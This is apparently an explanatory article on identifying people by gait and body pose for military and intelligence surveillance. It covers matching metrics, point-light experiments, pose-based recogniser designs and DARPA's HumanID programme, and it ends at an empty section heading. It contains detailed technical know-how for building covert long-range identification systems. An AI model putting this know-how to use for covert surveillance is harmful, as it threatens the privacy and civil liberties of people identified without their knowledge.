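# Identifying people by body pose and gait in military surveillance, and what it means for civil liberties

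## What it means to identify a person by body and walk

Gait recognition is a branch of biometrics, the identification of people by their physical and behavioural traits. A computer measures how somebody walks in a video and compares the result with recordings of people whose names are already on file. Many systems also measure the build of the body, and use the face when the camera can resolve one; researchers call this combination whole-body recognition. It appeals to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces because a camera can record a walk from far away, from behind and without the walker's knowledge, whereas a fingerprint reader requires touch. US intelligence research has funded systems that identify people from drones and towers, chiefly through a programme called BRIAR, and police have begun to adopt similar methods.

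### From a figure to a name

Suppose a watchtower camera films a figure crossing open ground at dusk. The figure is forty pixels tall and its head only five or six, too few for face recognition. Software can still do several things with the footage, and people often confuse them.

The most basic step is detection, in which software distinguishes a person from, say, a goat or a bush and draws a box around them. Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that thirty seconds of video become a single path across the ground. Neither step identifies the person, and the track ends when they walk behind a building.

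Re-identification means deciding whether a person on one camera, perhaps walking away from it, is the same person recorded earlier by another. *Gait-based Person Re-identification* (Nambiar, Bernardino and Nascimento, 2019) describes it as a way of carrying a track across "blind gaps", the stretches that no camera covers. The output is a label such as "person 17", which can be assigned without knowing who the person is. Most re-identification software relies on the colour and texture of clothes, which works for an afternoon but fails once people change them. Over days or weeks, only traits of the body are reliable, which is how gait came into the field.

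An analyst might suspect that the figure is a certain lorry driver whom a checkpoint camera filmed last week. Comparing the two recordings to see whether they show the same man is verification, a one-to-one check. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, put it as the question "is this person who he claims to be?" That wording fits a passport gate better than a watchtower, where the analyst proposes the identity and the man being watched has claimed nothing.

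Identification starts without a suspect, so the system compares the figure with everyone on file and tries to return a name. If the operators know that the person is on file, the search is closed-set, and the software only has to pick the best match. If the person may not be on file, the search is open-set, and the software must also be able to report no match. A watchtower search is open-set because anyone may walk past, including shepherds and children whom no one has recorded. Phillips and colleagues warn that specialists use "1 to many" for either kind of search, so an accuracy figure for a 1-to-many system means little unless the reader knows which kind the testers ran.

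Someone tracked only as Person 17 can be identified by name as soon as one camera in the chain films him showing a pass.

### What the software compares

Before software can compare two people, it has to describe each of them in numbers. *A Brief Survey on Person Recognition at a Distance* (Nalty, Peri and colleagues, 2022) divides the process into four stages: capturing the video, locating the person in it, extracting a numerical description, and comparing that description with others.

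A pose is the positions or angles of a person's joints in one video frame, for instance left knee bent, right arm forward. A skeleton is a pose recorded as joint points connected by lines. A single pose does little to identify someone, because other people take similar poses. Gait is the way a person walks, seen as a pattern over time. Its natural unit is the gait cycle, which runs from one contact of a foot with the ground to the next contact of the same foot. *Human Body Pose Estimation for Gait Identification* (Topham, Khan and colleagues, 2023) lists gait features including walking speed, cadence (steps per minute), and the length and width of the stride.

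A silhouette is a person's shape, cut out from the background in black and white. It preserves body shape (height, breadth and the proportions of trunk and limbs), but also any coat or rucksack. Topham and colleagues consider this a disadvantage compared with skeletons, which leave out the outline.

A trained model uses one or more of these to compute a signature, a list of numbers that represents one person. Signatures of the same person should be close together and far from those of other people. The footage of the unknown person is called the probe, and the stored signatures of known people make up the gallery. A system can name a person from their walk only if someone has already recorded that walk and attached the name, so every gallery raises the questions of who filmed these people, where, and on what pretext or authority.

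### Counting right and wrong answers

Each comparison between a probe and a gallery entry produces a similarity score. Except in a closed-set search, the operators must choose a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. Testers then count the results in four main ways, illustrated below with made-up numbers.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-k accuracy | How often the right person is among the k best matches in a closed-set search | Testers search 20 clips against a gallery of 50 people. The right person comes first for 12 clips and among the first five for 17. Rank-1 accuracy is 60%, Rank-5 accuracy 85%. |
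| True accept rate at a false accept rate (TAR at FAR) | The share of genuine pairs that the system accepts when it also accepts a stated share of false pairs | Of 10,000 pairs showing two different people, the threshold lets 10 through, a FAR of 0.1%. Of 100 pairs showing the same person twice, 70 clear it. TAR is 70% at a FAR of 0.1%. |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | The share of searches for people not in the gallery that wrongly return a match | Of 200 passers-by who are not in the gallery, 10 set off a match. FPIR is 5%. |
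| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | The share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them | Of 40 clips of people who are in the gallery, 8 return nobody or the wrong person. FNIR is 20%. |

Rank-k accuracy is the most common figure in research papers and the least informative about how a system would perform at a watchtower. It depends on the size of the gallery. Random guessing has a Rank-5 accuracy of 10% with 50 people in the gallery and 100% with five. The test is also closed-set, meaning that everyone searched for is already in the gallery. Phillips and colleagues point out that a closed-set search is mathematically an open-set search with the threshold at minus infinity, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of 1. Run this way, a system with a Rank-1 score of 60% would match every passerby to someone in the gallery, including people who aren't in it.

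Raising the match threshold means that fewer strangers set off a match, but the system also misses more of the people it is looking for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore compares fingerprint algorithms by fixing the FPIR and reporting the FNIR. An FNIR quoted without its FPIR is nearly useless. Even when both are given, results from different tests may not be comparable, because the tests can define a successful search differently. Phillips and colleagues count a search as successful, in the basic case, only when the right person ranks first and scores above the threshold, while in NIST's fingerprint test the right person can appear anywhere on a list of 100 candidates.

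A false accept rate is a rate per comparison, and a search makes as many comparisons as there are people in the gallery. If false matches are equally likely for everybody, NIST gives the relation as

FPIR = N × FMR

where N is the number of people in the gallery and FMR, the false match rate, is the chance that one comparison between two different people produces a match. Take an FMR of one in a thousand, which sounds strict. Against a gallery of 50 it gives an FPIR of 5%. Against a gallery of 500 it produces, on average, one false match for every two strangers who walk past. (The formula counts every false match, so for large galleries it overshoots the share of searches that go wrong; some searches return two wrong names.) A threshold that behaves well on a short watch list can therefore be useless on a long one.

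### The point-light experiments

Psychologists had the idea that a walk could identify a person well before engineers had the means to use it. Cutting, Proffitt and Kozlowski (1978) begin *A Biomechanical Invariant for Gait Perception* by observing that people can recognize a friend across a broad field, where the friend fills less than one degree of the visual field and clothes and hair are no help. They suspected that people recognize the friend's walk. To test this, they needed to show people a walk without any other cues, and the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson had found a way to do so.

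In experiments published in 1973, Johansson represented a moving body by bright spots at its main joints. Ten to twelve spots were enough to give viewers a compelling impression of a person walking, running or dancing. His result concerned recognising what a person was doing, and James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski, then at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, went on to ask whether viewers could recognise who it was. Their group wrapped reflective bicycle tape round the walkers' joints, shone bright lights on it, and turned the television picture's contrast up and its brightness down until only the patches showed. They put the camera slightly out of focus so that the patches became round dots.

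Cutting and Kozlowski (1977) reported in *Recognizing friends by their walk* that viewers could recognise themselves and others from the dots with little practice and no feedback. Lander and Bennetts (2025), in *Something in the way they move*, report that these viewers picked the right walker out of six friends 38% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The dots did help viewers identify the walkers, but even viewers who knew them well were wrong more often than right.

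The same laboratory learned more from an easier task, telling men from women. Kozlowski and Cutting (1977), in *Recognizing the sex of a walker from a dynamic point-light display*, found that viewers could do this from moving dots but not from still ones, and that unusual walking speeds or arm swings generally impaired their judgement. Viewers needed between 1.6 and 2.7 seconds, roughly two gait cycles, which Cutting and colleagues estimated was at least ten times as long as it takes to recognize the dots as a person.

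They also found that the way people move reveals their build. They measured seven men and seven women of about the same height and weight. The wider a walker's shoulders were relative to the hips, the more often viewers took the walker for a man (a correlation of 0.84), even though viewers saw everyone from the side, where those widths are hidden. One explanation Cutting and colleagues explore is that the torso twists with every step, and broader shoulders swing through a wider arc. One woman kept her arms clamped to her sides, and viewers' guesses about her sex were no better than chance.

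If build shapes the walk, an experiment with real walkers cannot show what the walk contributes by itself. Simhi and Yovel (2020), in *Dissociating gait from static appearance*, used virtual reality to separate the two. They tested fifty participants, giving the same computer-generated face and body different walks for different participants. Each participant studied ten figures approaching on foot, then had to pick them out, in new clothes, from among ten newcomers. Half the participants saw the test figures walking, and half saw them only standing, at a series of decreasing distances. Participants recognised figures more accurately and from farther away when the walk was more distinctive, as rated by a separate group. The effect disappeared for those who saw the figures standing. This is good evidence that a walk can identify someone apart from face and build, but the benefit was smaller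 for less distinctive walks, and most people's walks are not very distinctive. Simhi and Yovel also note that accuracy varied greatly and was often quite low in the older point-light studies, most of which used friends or people the viewers had learned to recognise.

### Gait beside the face and the fingerprint

Gait is mainly useful for identifying people when no good picture of the face is available. By 2010 the best face recognition software had an error rate under 1% at a false accept rate of one in a thousand, according to Phillips and colleagues, but that was on frontal photographs in studio-like light. Pictures from long-range cameras are degraded by air turbulence, blur, low resolution, awkward angles and poor light, according to Nalty and colleagues. A scarf or a turned head can also hide the face. Gait remains recognizable in many of these conditions because it involves the whole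 body and lasts several seconds. Nambiar and colleagues mention that people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, also use gait and build to tell others apart.

Gait can be observed from a distance, but it identifies people with less certainty than some other biometrics. Nambiar and colleagues class fingerprints, irises and faces as hard biometrics, and gait as a soft one, a trait that narrows the field without singling a person out as reliably. Topham and colleagues call a person's combination of speed, cadence and stride unique. It may be, if measured finely enough, but the human experiments do not show that, and Nalty and colleagues rate gait below both face verification and re-identification for telling people apart. Fingerprints are much more reliable. In September 2025, Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reported that an algorithm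 from the company Tech5 had searched 1.6 million index-finger images and missed about one person in a thousand, with a false positive identification rate of one in a thousand or lower.

Part of the gap comes from how alike people's movements are. A trait identifies people well if it differs between them and stays the same within each person. According to *Decoding identity from motion* (2020), a study of how people recognise themselves and others by movement, all human bodies obey the same dynamic laws, which leaves only small differences between people. Fingerprints can vary more because a finger works with almost any pattern of ridges.

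A person's walk also changes, whereas fingerprints last for life, barring scars. Gait varies with speed, illness, ageing and mood, and Nambiar and colleagues add the ground underfoot, shoes, clothes and whatever the person is carrying. The figure below the watchtower may be walking uphill in boots with a sack on one shoulder, while the gallery shows him strolling across a car park. An injury can make someone easier to recognise, but a limp may be gone in a month. People can also change their walk on purpose by switching shoes or picking up a load, which seems to conflict with Nambiar and colleagues' description of gait as hard to fake. Lander and Bennetts found surprisingly little research on how much one person's walk varies from day to day with tiredness or mood, and how much that hurts recognition.

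## How video is turned into a pose-based signature

Two clips of the same man walking never match exactly. They can differ in length, in his distance from the camera, in which foot he leads with and in what he is carrying. A pose-based system finds and follows the person in each clip, estimates the positions of a few joints in every frame, and normalises them to remove as much of the camera's influence as it can. A neural network then relates the joints to one another within each frame, relates the frames to one another, and pools the result into a signature of a few hundred numbers. The system measures the distance between this signature and those stored in the gallery.

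### Finding the joints

Detection and tracking produce a series of image crops that should all show the same person. If two people cross paths and the tracker swaps them, the later steps combine both people's movements into one signature and cannot correct the mistake. Some newer trackers, such as Meta's SAM 3, also separate the person from the rest of the image in every frame, which keeps a bystander's arm out of the next step.

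Pose estimation locates a person's joints in each video frame. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Skeleton-based Gait Recognition* (Teepe, Gilg and colleagues, 2022) describes the common method. A network takes a cropped image of the person and produces one heatmap per joint, a grid with high values where the joint probably is. The software takes the peak of each heatmap as the joint's position and stores a confidence score with it. Most gait researchers use 17 points: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. There are no points for the toes, heels, fingers or spine. Each frame becomes 34 coordinates, so two seconds of video at 30 frames a second become 2,040.

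Topham and colleagues distinguish this 2D estimation, which locates joints in the image, from 3D estimation, which adds their depth. An ordinary camera does not record depth, so a 3D estimator has to infer it from what it learned about bodies in training.

Estimators often process each frame separately, so an estimated knee can jump back and forth while the real knee moves smoothly. *GaitRef* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reduces this jitter by correcting the joints with information from the silhouettes in the same clip. Teepe and colleagues instead add more errors, shifting joints at random during training so that the recogniser learns to tolerate bad estimates. Their recogniser's accuracy still depends on the estimator. On the same videos, in one camera view, it ranked the right person first 54% of the time with joints from AlphaPose and 33% with joints from OpenPose.

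### Removing the effect of the camera

Raw joint positions depend heavily on the camera. If a person crosses the picture or comes closer while holding the same pose, the joint positions change but the angles between the bones stay the same.

Take a walker filmed from the side, with his hip at (0, 0), his knee at (0.1, −0.4) and his ankle at (0, −0.8). Fu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *GPGait*, compute the angle at a joint from the sides of the triangle around it. The squared length of the thigh is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. The shin has the same length, and the squared distance from hip to ankle is 0.64. The law of cosines gives

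cos(knee angle) = (0.17 + 0.17 − 0.64) / (2 × 0.17) = −0.88

The angle is about 152 degrees. A straight leg would make 180, so the knee bends by about 28 degrees.

Doubling the size of the figure and moving it three units right and two up puts the hip at (3, 2), the knee at (3.2, 1.2) and the ankle at (3, 0.4). The squared lengths become 0.68, 0.68 and 2.56, each four times what it was, so the ratio is still −0.88 and the knee still bends by 28 degrees.

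Moving the camera around the man does change the measured knee angle. From 45 degrees to the side, the knee's forward offset shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.07 and the bend appears to be 20 degrees. From straight ahead, the offset vanishes and the leg looks straight. Pan, Chen and colleagues treat this as a central weakness of pose methods in *Towards Complete-View and High-Level Pose-based Gait Recognition* (2022). They trained a network to take a walk filmed from one angle and generate the pose sequences that cameras at other angles would have recorded.

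Low resolution is also a problem. The figure below the watchtower is forty pixels tall, so its hip and ankle are roughly twenty pixels apart, and the 28-degree bend puts the knee only two and a half pixels forward of the line between them. An estimator that misplaces the knee by two pixels can erase most of that bend or add a nearly equal one to a straight leg.

Angles alone discard a lot of information, so recognisers usually take in normalised joint positions too. GPGait first rotates the skeleton upright if the line from neck to hips tilts by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). It then scales every skeleton to the same height and measures all positions from the neck. The rotation is meant to correct for a tilted camera, but the software can't distinguish a tilted camera from a stoop, so it can also remove a stoop that would help to identify someone.

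Rescaling also removes his height. Fu and colleagues accept this loss deliberately. Relative height helps to separate people within one collection of footage, where the cameras stay in place, but it is misleading on another camera at another distance, since a tall man far away and a short man close up can occupy the same number of pixels. Rescaling preserves proportions, such as the length of the legs relative to the trunk.

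### From joints to a signature

The recogniser now has, for every frame, a small skeleton in a standard position. Many designs treat it as a graph, a set of points (the joints) joined by links (the bones), and process it by graph convolution. In each layer, every joint's numbers become a weighted mixture of its own and those of the joints it connects to. Teepe and colleagues use the standard rule, which in compact form is

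X′ = σ(Â X Θ)

X is a table with one row of numbers per joint. Â is a fixed table that controls the mixing. Its entry for joints i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if a bone links them or they are the same joint, and zero otherwise, where dᵢ is the number of joints linked to joint i, plus one. Θ holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

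Suppose the skeleton had only the hip, knee and ankle from the example, and each joint held only its horizontal position, which is 0 for the hip, 0.1 for the knee and 0 for the ankle. The knee has two links, so its d is 3, while the hip and ankle have one link each and a d of 2. After mixing, the knee holds 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033, and the hip and ankle each hold 0.1 × 1/√6 = 0.041. The hip's number now reflects how far forward the knee is. After a second layer, the ankle's number also includes information from the hip, two bones away.

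The three numbers were up to 0.1 apart and are now within 0.01 of each other. Too many layers can make the joints nearly indistinguishable, a problem called over-smoothing. GPGait limits this by letting joints exchange information only within a body part, such as an arm, in the early layers and within larger regions later.

The recogniser must also relate the frames to one another, because a skeleton in one frame shows only a pose. *Gait Identification under Surveillance Environment based on Human Skeleton* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete system that does this in a typical way. Each layer combines data from neighbouring joints, then takes a weighted sum for each joint over nine frames, the current one and four on either side. At 25 frames a second, that covers about a third of a second. The system stacks ten layers, two of which also halve the number of time steps, so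 its output draws on most or all of a short clip.

Clips vary in length, but signatures must all be the same length, so the network then pools. For each of 256 features, Zheng and colleagues keep only the highest value found at any joint at any time. The resulting 256 numbers are the signature. Pooling discards the time of each peak, so any information about timing must already be in the features.

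To identify someone, the system computes the straight-line distance between the probe's signature and every signature in the gallery, then returns the name attached to the nearest one. Teepe and colleagues use the angle between signatures instead. Zheng and colleagues' matching rule always returns a name, however distant the nearest match, so it suits only closed-set searches, in which the person is known to be in the gallery.

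### Training on triplets

Before training, the distances mean nothing. The usual remedy is the triplet loss, which uses three clips at a time: an anchor, a second clip of the same person, and a clip of somebody else. The loss is

L = max(d(same) − d(different) + margin, 0)

where each d is the distance from the anchor's signature. Suppose the two clips of one person are 0.4 apart, the stranger is 0.5 away, and the margin is 0.2. The ordering is already correct, yet the loss is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1, because the stranger is only 0.1 farther away and the margin requires 0.2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Once the distances are, say, 0.3 and 0.6, the formula inside the brackets gives −0.1, the loss is zero, and this triplet has no further effect.

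Most random triplets are easy and soon stop contributing to training. Zheng and colleagues therefore draw 32 clips at a time, four each from eight people, and for every anchor pick the most distant clip of the same person and the nearest clip of anyone else. These pairs would often show the same man with and without a coat, and two different men of similar build.

Many current systems add a second loss. *GaitKD* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the network must also identify the person in each training clip from a fixed list. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right person, so it is 1.39 if the probability is 25% and 0.11 if it is 90%.

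Later searches use only the distances between signatures, not the fixed list of people from training. Zheng and colleagues trained their network on 62 of the 124 people in CASIA-B, a Chinese collection of walking videos, and tested it on the other 62. An operator can therefore add someone new to the gallery by running one clip through the network, without retraining it.

### Pose designs from 2017 to 2023

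Researchers measured joints to recognize people long before they had good pose estimators. *Spatial Transformer Network on Skeleton-based Gait Recognition* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes early work by Mark Nixon's group, which split the swing of the legs into its component frequencies and used them to tell ten people apart. Others then designed features by hand, a tedious process that had to be justified separately for each database.

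According to Teepe and colleagues, the first system to run a modern pose estimator and feed its output to a deep network was the Pose-Based Temporal-Spatial Network, which Rijun Liao and colleagues introduced in 2017. It used a convolutional network to process the arrangement of the joints and a recurrent network to work through the frames in order, keeping a memory of earlier ones. The same group followed it with PoseGait, which estimated joints in 3D and computed angles, bone lengths and joint motion from them before any learning began.

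*GaitGraph* (2021) applied graph convolution to the natural graph structure of skeletons. Its successor, Teepe and colleagues' GaitGraph2, splits the input into three streams. The first holds joint positions, both absolute and relative to the nose or neck. The second holds velocities, or how far each joint moves by the next frame and by the one after. The third holds the length and angle of each bone. When identifying someone, the system also computes signatures for the clip mirrored left to right and for the clip played backwards, and joins them to the original clip's signature.

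Graph convolution passes information along the bones. The left arm swings with the right leg in walking, but the left wrist and right ankle are six links apart on the usual skeleton, so information needs six layers to travel between them. Zhang and colleagues' GaitTR replaces the fixed links with attention, the mechanism behind large language models. For each joint, the network computes a score against every other joint, divides it by a constant and converts the scaled scores into shares that add up to one. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The left wrist can therefore use information directly from the right ankle, and the shares change from frame to frame. GaitTR alternates attention between joints with convolution over time, and averages the result into 128 numbers.

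GaitGraph2 and GaitTR worked well on the footage they were trained on but failed almost completely on footage from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues, several of whom worked at Beijing Normal University and the Chinese gait-recognition company Watrix, designed GPGait to deal with this. It combines the normalisation already described with a network that has separate branches for joints, bones and angles. The network pools each body part separately and produces 19 lists of 256 numbers, whereas GaitTR produces one list of 128.

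SkeletonGait turns the skeleton back into a picture. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *SkeletonGait*, centre the body on the hips, scale it to a fixed height and draw each joint as a blurred spot. The brightness of a pixel is

J = Σ c × exp(−r² / 2σ²)

summed over the joints, where r is the pixel's distance from the joint, c is the estimator's confidence in that joint, and σ, which they set to 8 pixels, controls the blur. If the estimator is 90% confident about a knee, the pixel at its centre has a brightness of 0.9, a pixel 8 away has 0.55, and a pixel 24 away has 0.01. A doubtful joint leaves only a faint mark. A second map draws the limbs in the same way, using the distance to the nearest point on the bone and the lower of the two joints' confidence scores.

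The drawing lets Fan and colleagues use DeepGaitV2, an image network built for silhouettes, after changing only its first layer to accept two maps instead of one outline. They can also compare the two inputs fairly. If the same network does worse on skeleton maps than on silhouettes, the difference comes largely from body shape, which the maps leave out.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to exclude body shape. A pose estimator produces heatmaps, which are blurred images of the joints, and a recogniser could use these directly. Fan and colleagues avoided this because the heatmaps can carry traces of body shape, which a pose method is supposed to exclude. Fu, Hou and colleagues did use heatmaps in *Cut out the Middleman*, partly because they attribute the poor performance of bare skeletons to the loss of body shape. Someone measuring how well a walk alone identifies people should exclude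 these traces, but someone building a surveillance system has good reason to use them.

### MHRGait

*MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) replaces joint coordinates with the controls of a digital puppet, which animators call a rig and move by setting values such as the bend of the left knee. Its rig, the Momentum Human Rig (MHR), keeps these controls separate from the size of the skeleton and the shape of the body's surface. The knee angle, which earlier systems had to work out from three joints, is one of MHR's basic settings.

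An existing model called SAM 3D Body estimates 389 MHR parameters from each video frame. Duan and colleagues keep 184 and remove the rest. Of those removed, 129 are always zero, including all 72 for facial expression. Another 73 describe the scale of the skeleton and the shape of the body, and three describe the direction the whole body faces, which can depend on the camera.

The 184 parameters fall into eight groups, six for the body and two for the hands. The torso and head have 24, each arm 10, each leg and foot 13, and a group Duan and colleagues call body flexibility has 6. Each hand has 54, or 108 in total for both.

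A separate layer for each group converts its parameters into 256 numbers, so the 6 for flexibility and the 54 for a hand end up the same size. The network also adds a list of 256 numbers, the hub, which gathers information from the groups. Body and hands then pass through two separate networks of identical design. Each has four rounds of mixing, which first combine values across groups, so that the arm swing can affect how the network represents the opposite leg, and then combine values within each group. The network then takes a weighted average of the groups, computing new weights for every frame, and joins the result to the hub.

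To capture movement, the network compresses each frame's 256 numbers to 64, runs a convolution over nine frames, expands the result back to 256 and adds it to the original numbers. It then keeps the highest value of each feature over the whole clip. The signature consists of 256 numbers for the body and 256 for the hands. Accuracy fell sharply when Duan and colleagues fed in the 184 parameters as one undivided list instead of grouping them by anatomy.

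This recogniser has 2.76 million parameters and needs 0.69 billion arithmetic operations for a 30-frame clip, which is very little. But those figures exclude SAM 3, which tracks the person, and SAM 3D Body, which estimates the rig. In Duan and colleagues' tests, these two models together took about 92 milliseconds per frame and used 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, so preparing 30 frames, about one second of video, takes nearly three seconds. Tracking and cutting out the figure takes a little under half of that time, and recovering the pose takes the rest.

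The recogniser also inherits every error in the pose estimates. Duan and colleagues train it on the finished estimates and leave the two upstream models unchanged, so training the recogniser can't correct those models' errors. They list robustness to bad estimates as future work. The hands are an obvious concern. Including them raised Rank-1 accuracy on one collection of test footage from 55.5% to 68.2%, but on the watchtower's forty-pixel figure a hand would be only about four pixels long. SAM 3D Body would presumably still output 54 parameters for it, based mostly on what hands usually look like.

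Dropping the 73 size and shape parameters does not fully remove information about the person's build either. In the point-light experiments, the movement of the dots reflected shoulder width even though viewers could not see the shoulders, and the MHR controls record movement in far more detail.

### Silhouettes and colour video

Only a minority of gait recognisers use pose. For most of the past decade, the most accurate ones used silhouettes. They scale each silhouette to a standard size, often 64 pixels high, and pass the sequence through an image network. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual design, in which the network divides its internal representation of the body into horizontal strips and produces a separate part of the signature for each strip. DeepGaitV2 uses 16 strips with 256 numbers each.

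Silhouettes require no joint estimates, but they show coats and bags. Teepe and colleagues point out that they also show hairstyle, and consider some silhouette methods closer to re-identification by appearance than to recognition by walk. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) add in *GaitSTR* that silhouettes lose detail wherever one part of the body overlaps another, such as when an arm swings in front of the trunk. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a general model for text and images, could often recognise the phase of the gait cycle from silhouettes but had difficulty locating the right leg. They therefore guided a silhouette network with the names of eight phases, such as "initial contact" and "mid swing".

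*DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness of silhouettes. Most small patches of the picture contain no information, because every pixel inside the outline is white and every pixel outside it is black. The paper lists the input sizes as 64 × 64 pixels for a silhouette, 17 × 2 coordinates for a skeleton, and 6,890 × 3 for a common 3D mesh of the body surface. It rates the mesh best at distinguishing people and the skeleton worst, but the mesh is so large that recognisers rarely take it in directly.

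BigGait works from ordinary colour video instead of outlines or joints. It processes the video with DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta trained on a huge number of images without human labels. According to *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which describes BigGait as part of the long-range system FarSight, three branches adapt DINOv2's output for gait recognition. One removes the background, another transforms the remaining features, and the third suppresses fine texture, such as the pattern on a shirt, until the result resembles a skeleton. A conventional gait network then turns their output into a signature. BigGait avoids the errors of separate silhouette or joint models, but its input video shows the person's full appearance, and it relies on training to filter out clothing.

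Duan and colleagues compared the designs on 30-frame clips:

| Design | Input per frame | How it relates parts of the body | Signature | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitGraph2 | 17 joints | Graph convolution | 1 × 128 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| GaitTR | 17 joints | Attention | 1 × 128 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| GPGait | 17 normalised joints, bones, angles | Graph convolution within body parts | 19 × 256 | 3.78 | 2.03 |
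| SkeletonGait | Drawn maps of joints and limbs | Image convolution | 16 × 256 | 8.45 | 83.25 |
| MHRGait | 184 rig controls | Mixing between eight groups | 2 × 256 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| DeepGaitV2 | Silhouette | Image convolution | 16 × 256 | 8.45 | 83.16 |
| BigGait | Colour image | Large vision model, then image convolution | 16 × 256 | 30.78 | 869.37 |

On these figures, BigGait needs over 1,200 times as many operations as MHRGait. The comparison favours MHRGait, because BigGait's total appears to include its large vision model, while MHRGait's excludes SAM 3 and SAM 3D Body. Heavy recognisers may also come to need less computation. Li and colleagues train small silhouette networks to imitate the decisions of larger ones, which adds no computation when the small networks run.

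### Combining pose with silhouettes

Many recent systems use both silhouettes and skeletons because the two have different weaknesses. A system can combine them in the image, inside the network or at the final comparison.

Lin and colleagues combine the pose with the silhouette in the image itself. They draw the limbs as lines and the joints as discs with a radius of 8 pixels, which helps to absorb errors in the joint positions. They then compress three consecutive drawings into one image that records the direction of change, and paste it inside the white area of the silhouette without altering the outline. A second branch of their network processes the parameters of a 3D body model.

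Fan and colleagues' SkeletonGait++ combines silhouettes and skeleton maps inside the network. Each passes through its own early layers, and then a small extra network assigns each a weight at every point of the image. Where darkness has ruined the outline of the legs, the skeleton can dominate, while the silhouette still contributes around the shoulders. Adding the two sets of features together without these weights worked almost as well.

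Duan and colleagues combine silhouette and pose only at the end, when signatures are compared. Their system, MHRGait++, produces 16 lists of numbers from the silhouette and two from the pose. The conventional approach measures the distance between probe and gallery for each of the 18 lists and takes the average. This gives pose 2/18 of the weight, about 11%, only because its signature has fewer parts.

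Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a man has put on a heavy coat since the gallery clip. His silhouette distance to his own gallery entry is 0.9 on every strip, and his pose distance is 0.3. A stranger in the gallery, who happens to own a similar coat, is at 0.8 on both. The simple average for the right man is (16 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3) / 18 = 0.83, and for the stranger 0.8, so the system names the stranger. Duan and colleagues first average within each kind of evidence and then combine the two results:

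D = (1 − α) × D(silhouette) + α × D(pose)

With α at 0.5, the right man's distance is 0.6 and the stranger's is still 0.8. In their tests, this change alone raised average Rank-1 accuracy on one collection from 85.2% to 90.0%, without retraining the network.

Equal weights are a reasonable default but may not suit a given camera. They give both kinds of evidence equal influence only if the two distances vary over a similar range. Duan and colleagues found that an α of 0.7 worked nearly as well as 0.5, but that 0.9 was worse than using silhouettes alone. The weight is also the same for every clip, so the silhouette still counts for half of the distance at night, when it may be in fragments.

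## Military and intelligence systems for identification at long range

In September 1999 David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told a meeting of biometrics specialists about a newly approved study on recognising people from a distance. He thought the work was important for guarding against terrorists who might be studying a building before attacking it (Daukantas, *Agency aims to ID from afar*, 1999).

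### DARPA's HumanID programme

The study became Human Identification at a Distance, or HumanID. DARPA's description of it survives in *Human ID at a Distance (HumanID)*, a copy kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group. The programme was meant to give early warning of attacks on military installations. Jonathon Phillips managed the programme, and several of the definitions used above come from his later work on evaluating face recognition.

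By the end of fiscal year 2002, HumanID had a pilot system for identifying people outdoors at military sites and had tested long-range face recognition at 25 to 150 feet (8 to 46 metres). Gait recognition was at an earlier stage. The programme had built a low-power radar to classify gait and measured how well gait could be recognised from video. DARPA planned to combine face and gait recognition in a system that worked day and night, and to reach 150 metres with ordinary cameras in fiscal year 2004.

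Universities did much of the gait research. The University of Southampton's *Automatic Gait Recognition* project, which DARPA funded from 2000 to 2002, built a database of people walking, together with five American partners. Two of those partners worked on forerunners of today's pose methods, though neither had a modern pose estimator to find the joints. Georgia Tech's *Human Identification at a Distance* project estimated a walker's build and stride, and tried to identify people by how their joint angles change over a step. The University of Maryland used 2D and 3D models of the body.

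The programme's most lasting product was a public test, which Sarkar, Phillips and colleagues describe in *The HumanID Gait Challenge Problem* (2005). In Florida, 122 volunteers walked round two outdoor ellipses, one on grass and one on concrete, in view of two cameras. Many walked again in other shoes or with a six-kilogram briefcase, and 33 came back six months later. This produced 1,870 video sequences, in which the walkers were about 100 pixels tall.

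Sarkar and colleagues then ran a deliberately simple algorithm, which cut out silhouettes and measured how well they overlapped from frame to frame. It identified 78% of walkers in the easiest of twelve experiments and 3% in the hardest, where guessing would have been right slightly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy fell most when the surface changed from grass to concrete and when the recordings were six months apart. Results from such a weak algorithm can't establish the limits of gait as a biometric, but they did show that earlier tests had been too easy. When the challenge first appeared in 2002, several algorithms with perfect scores on older footage did worse than this baseline. By the end of 2003, newer algorithms had outperformed it.

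HumanID had ended by then. DARPA had run it from the Information Awareness Office, better known for Total Information Awareness, a project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. That project alarmed Congress, which ordered the office closed in September 2003 and let only a few of its projects continue, not including HumanID. In March 2004 The Washington Times (2004) described Maryland's DARPA funding as having ended, and reported an estimate that proving the value of gait studies might take ten years.

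### The conditions BRIAR set

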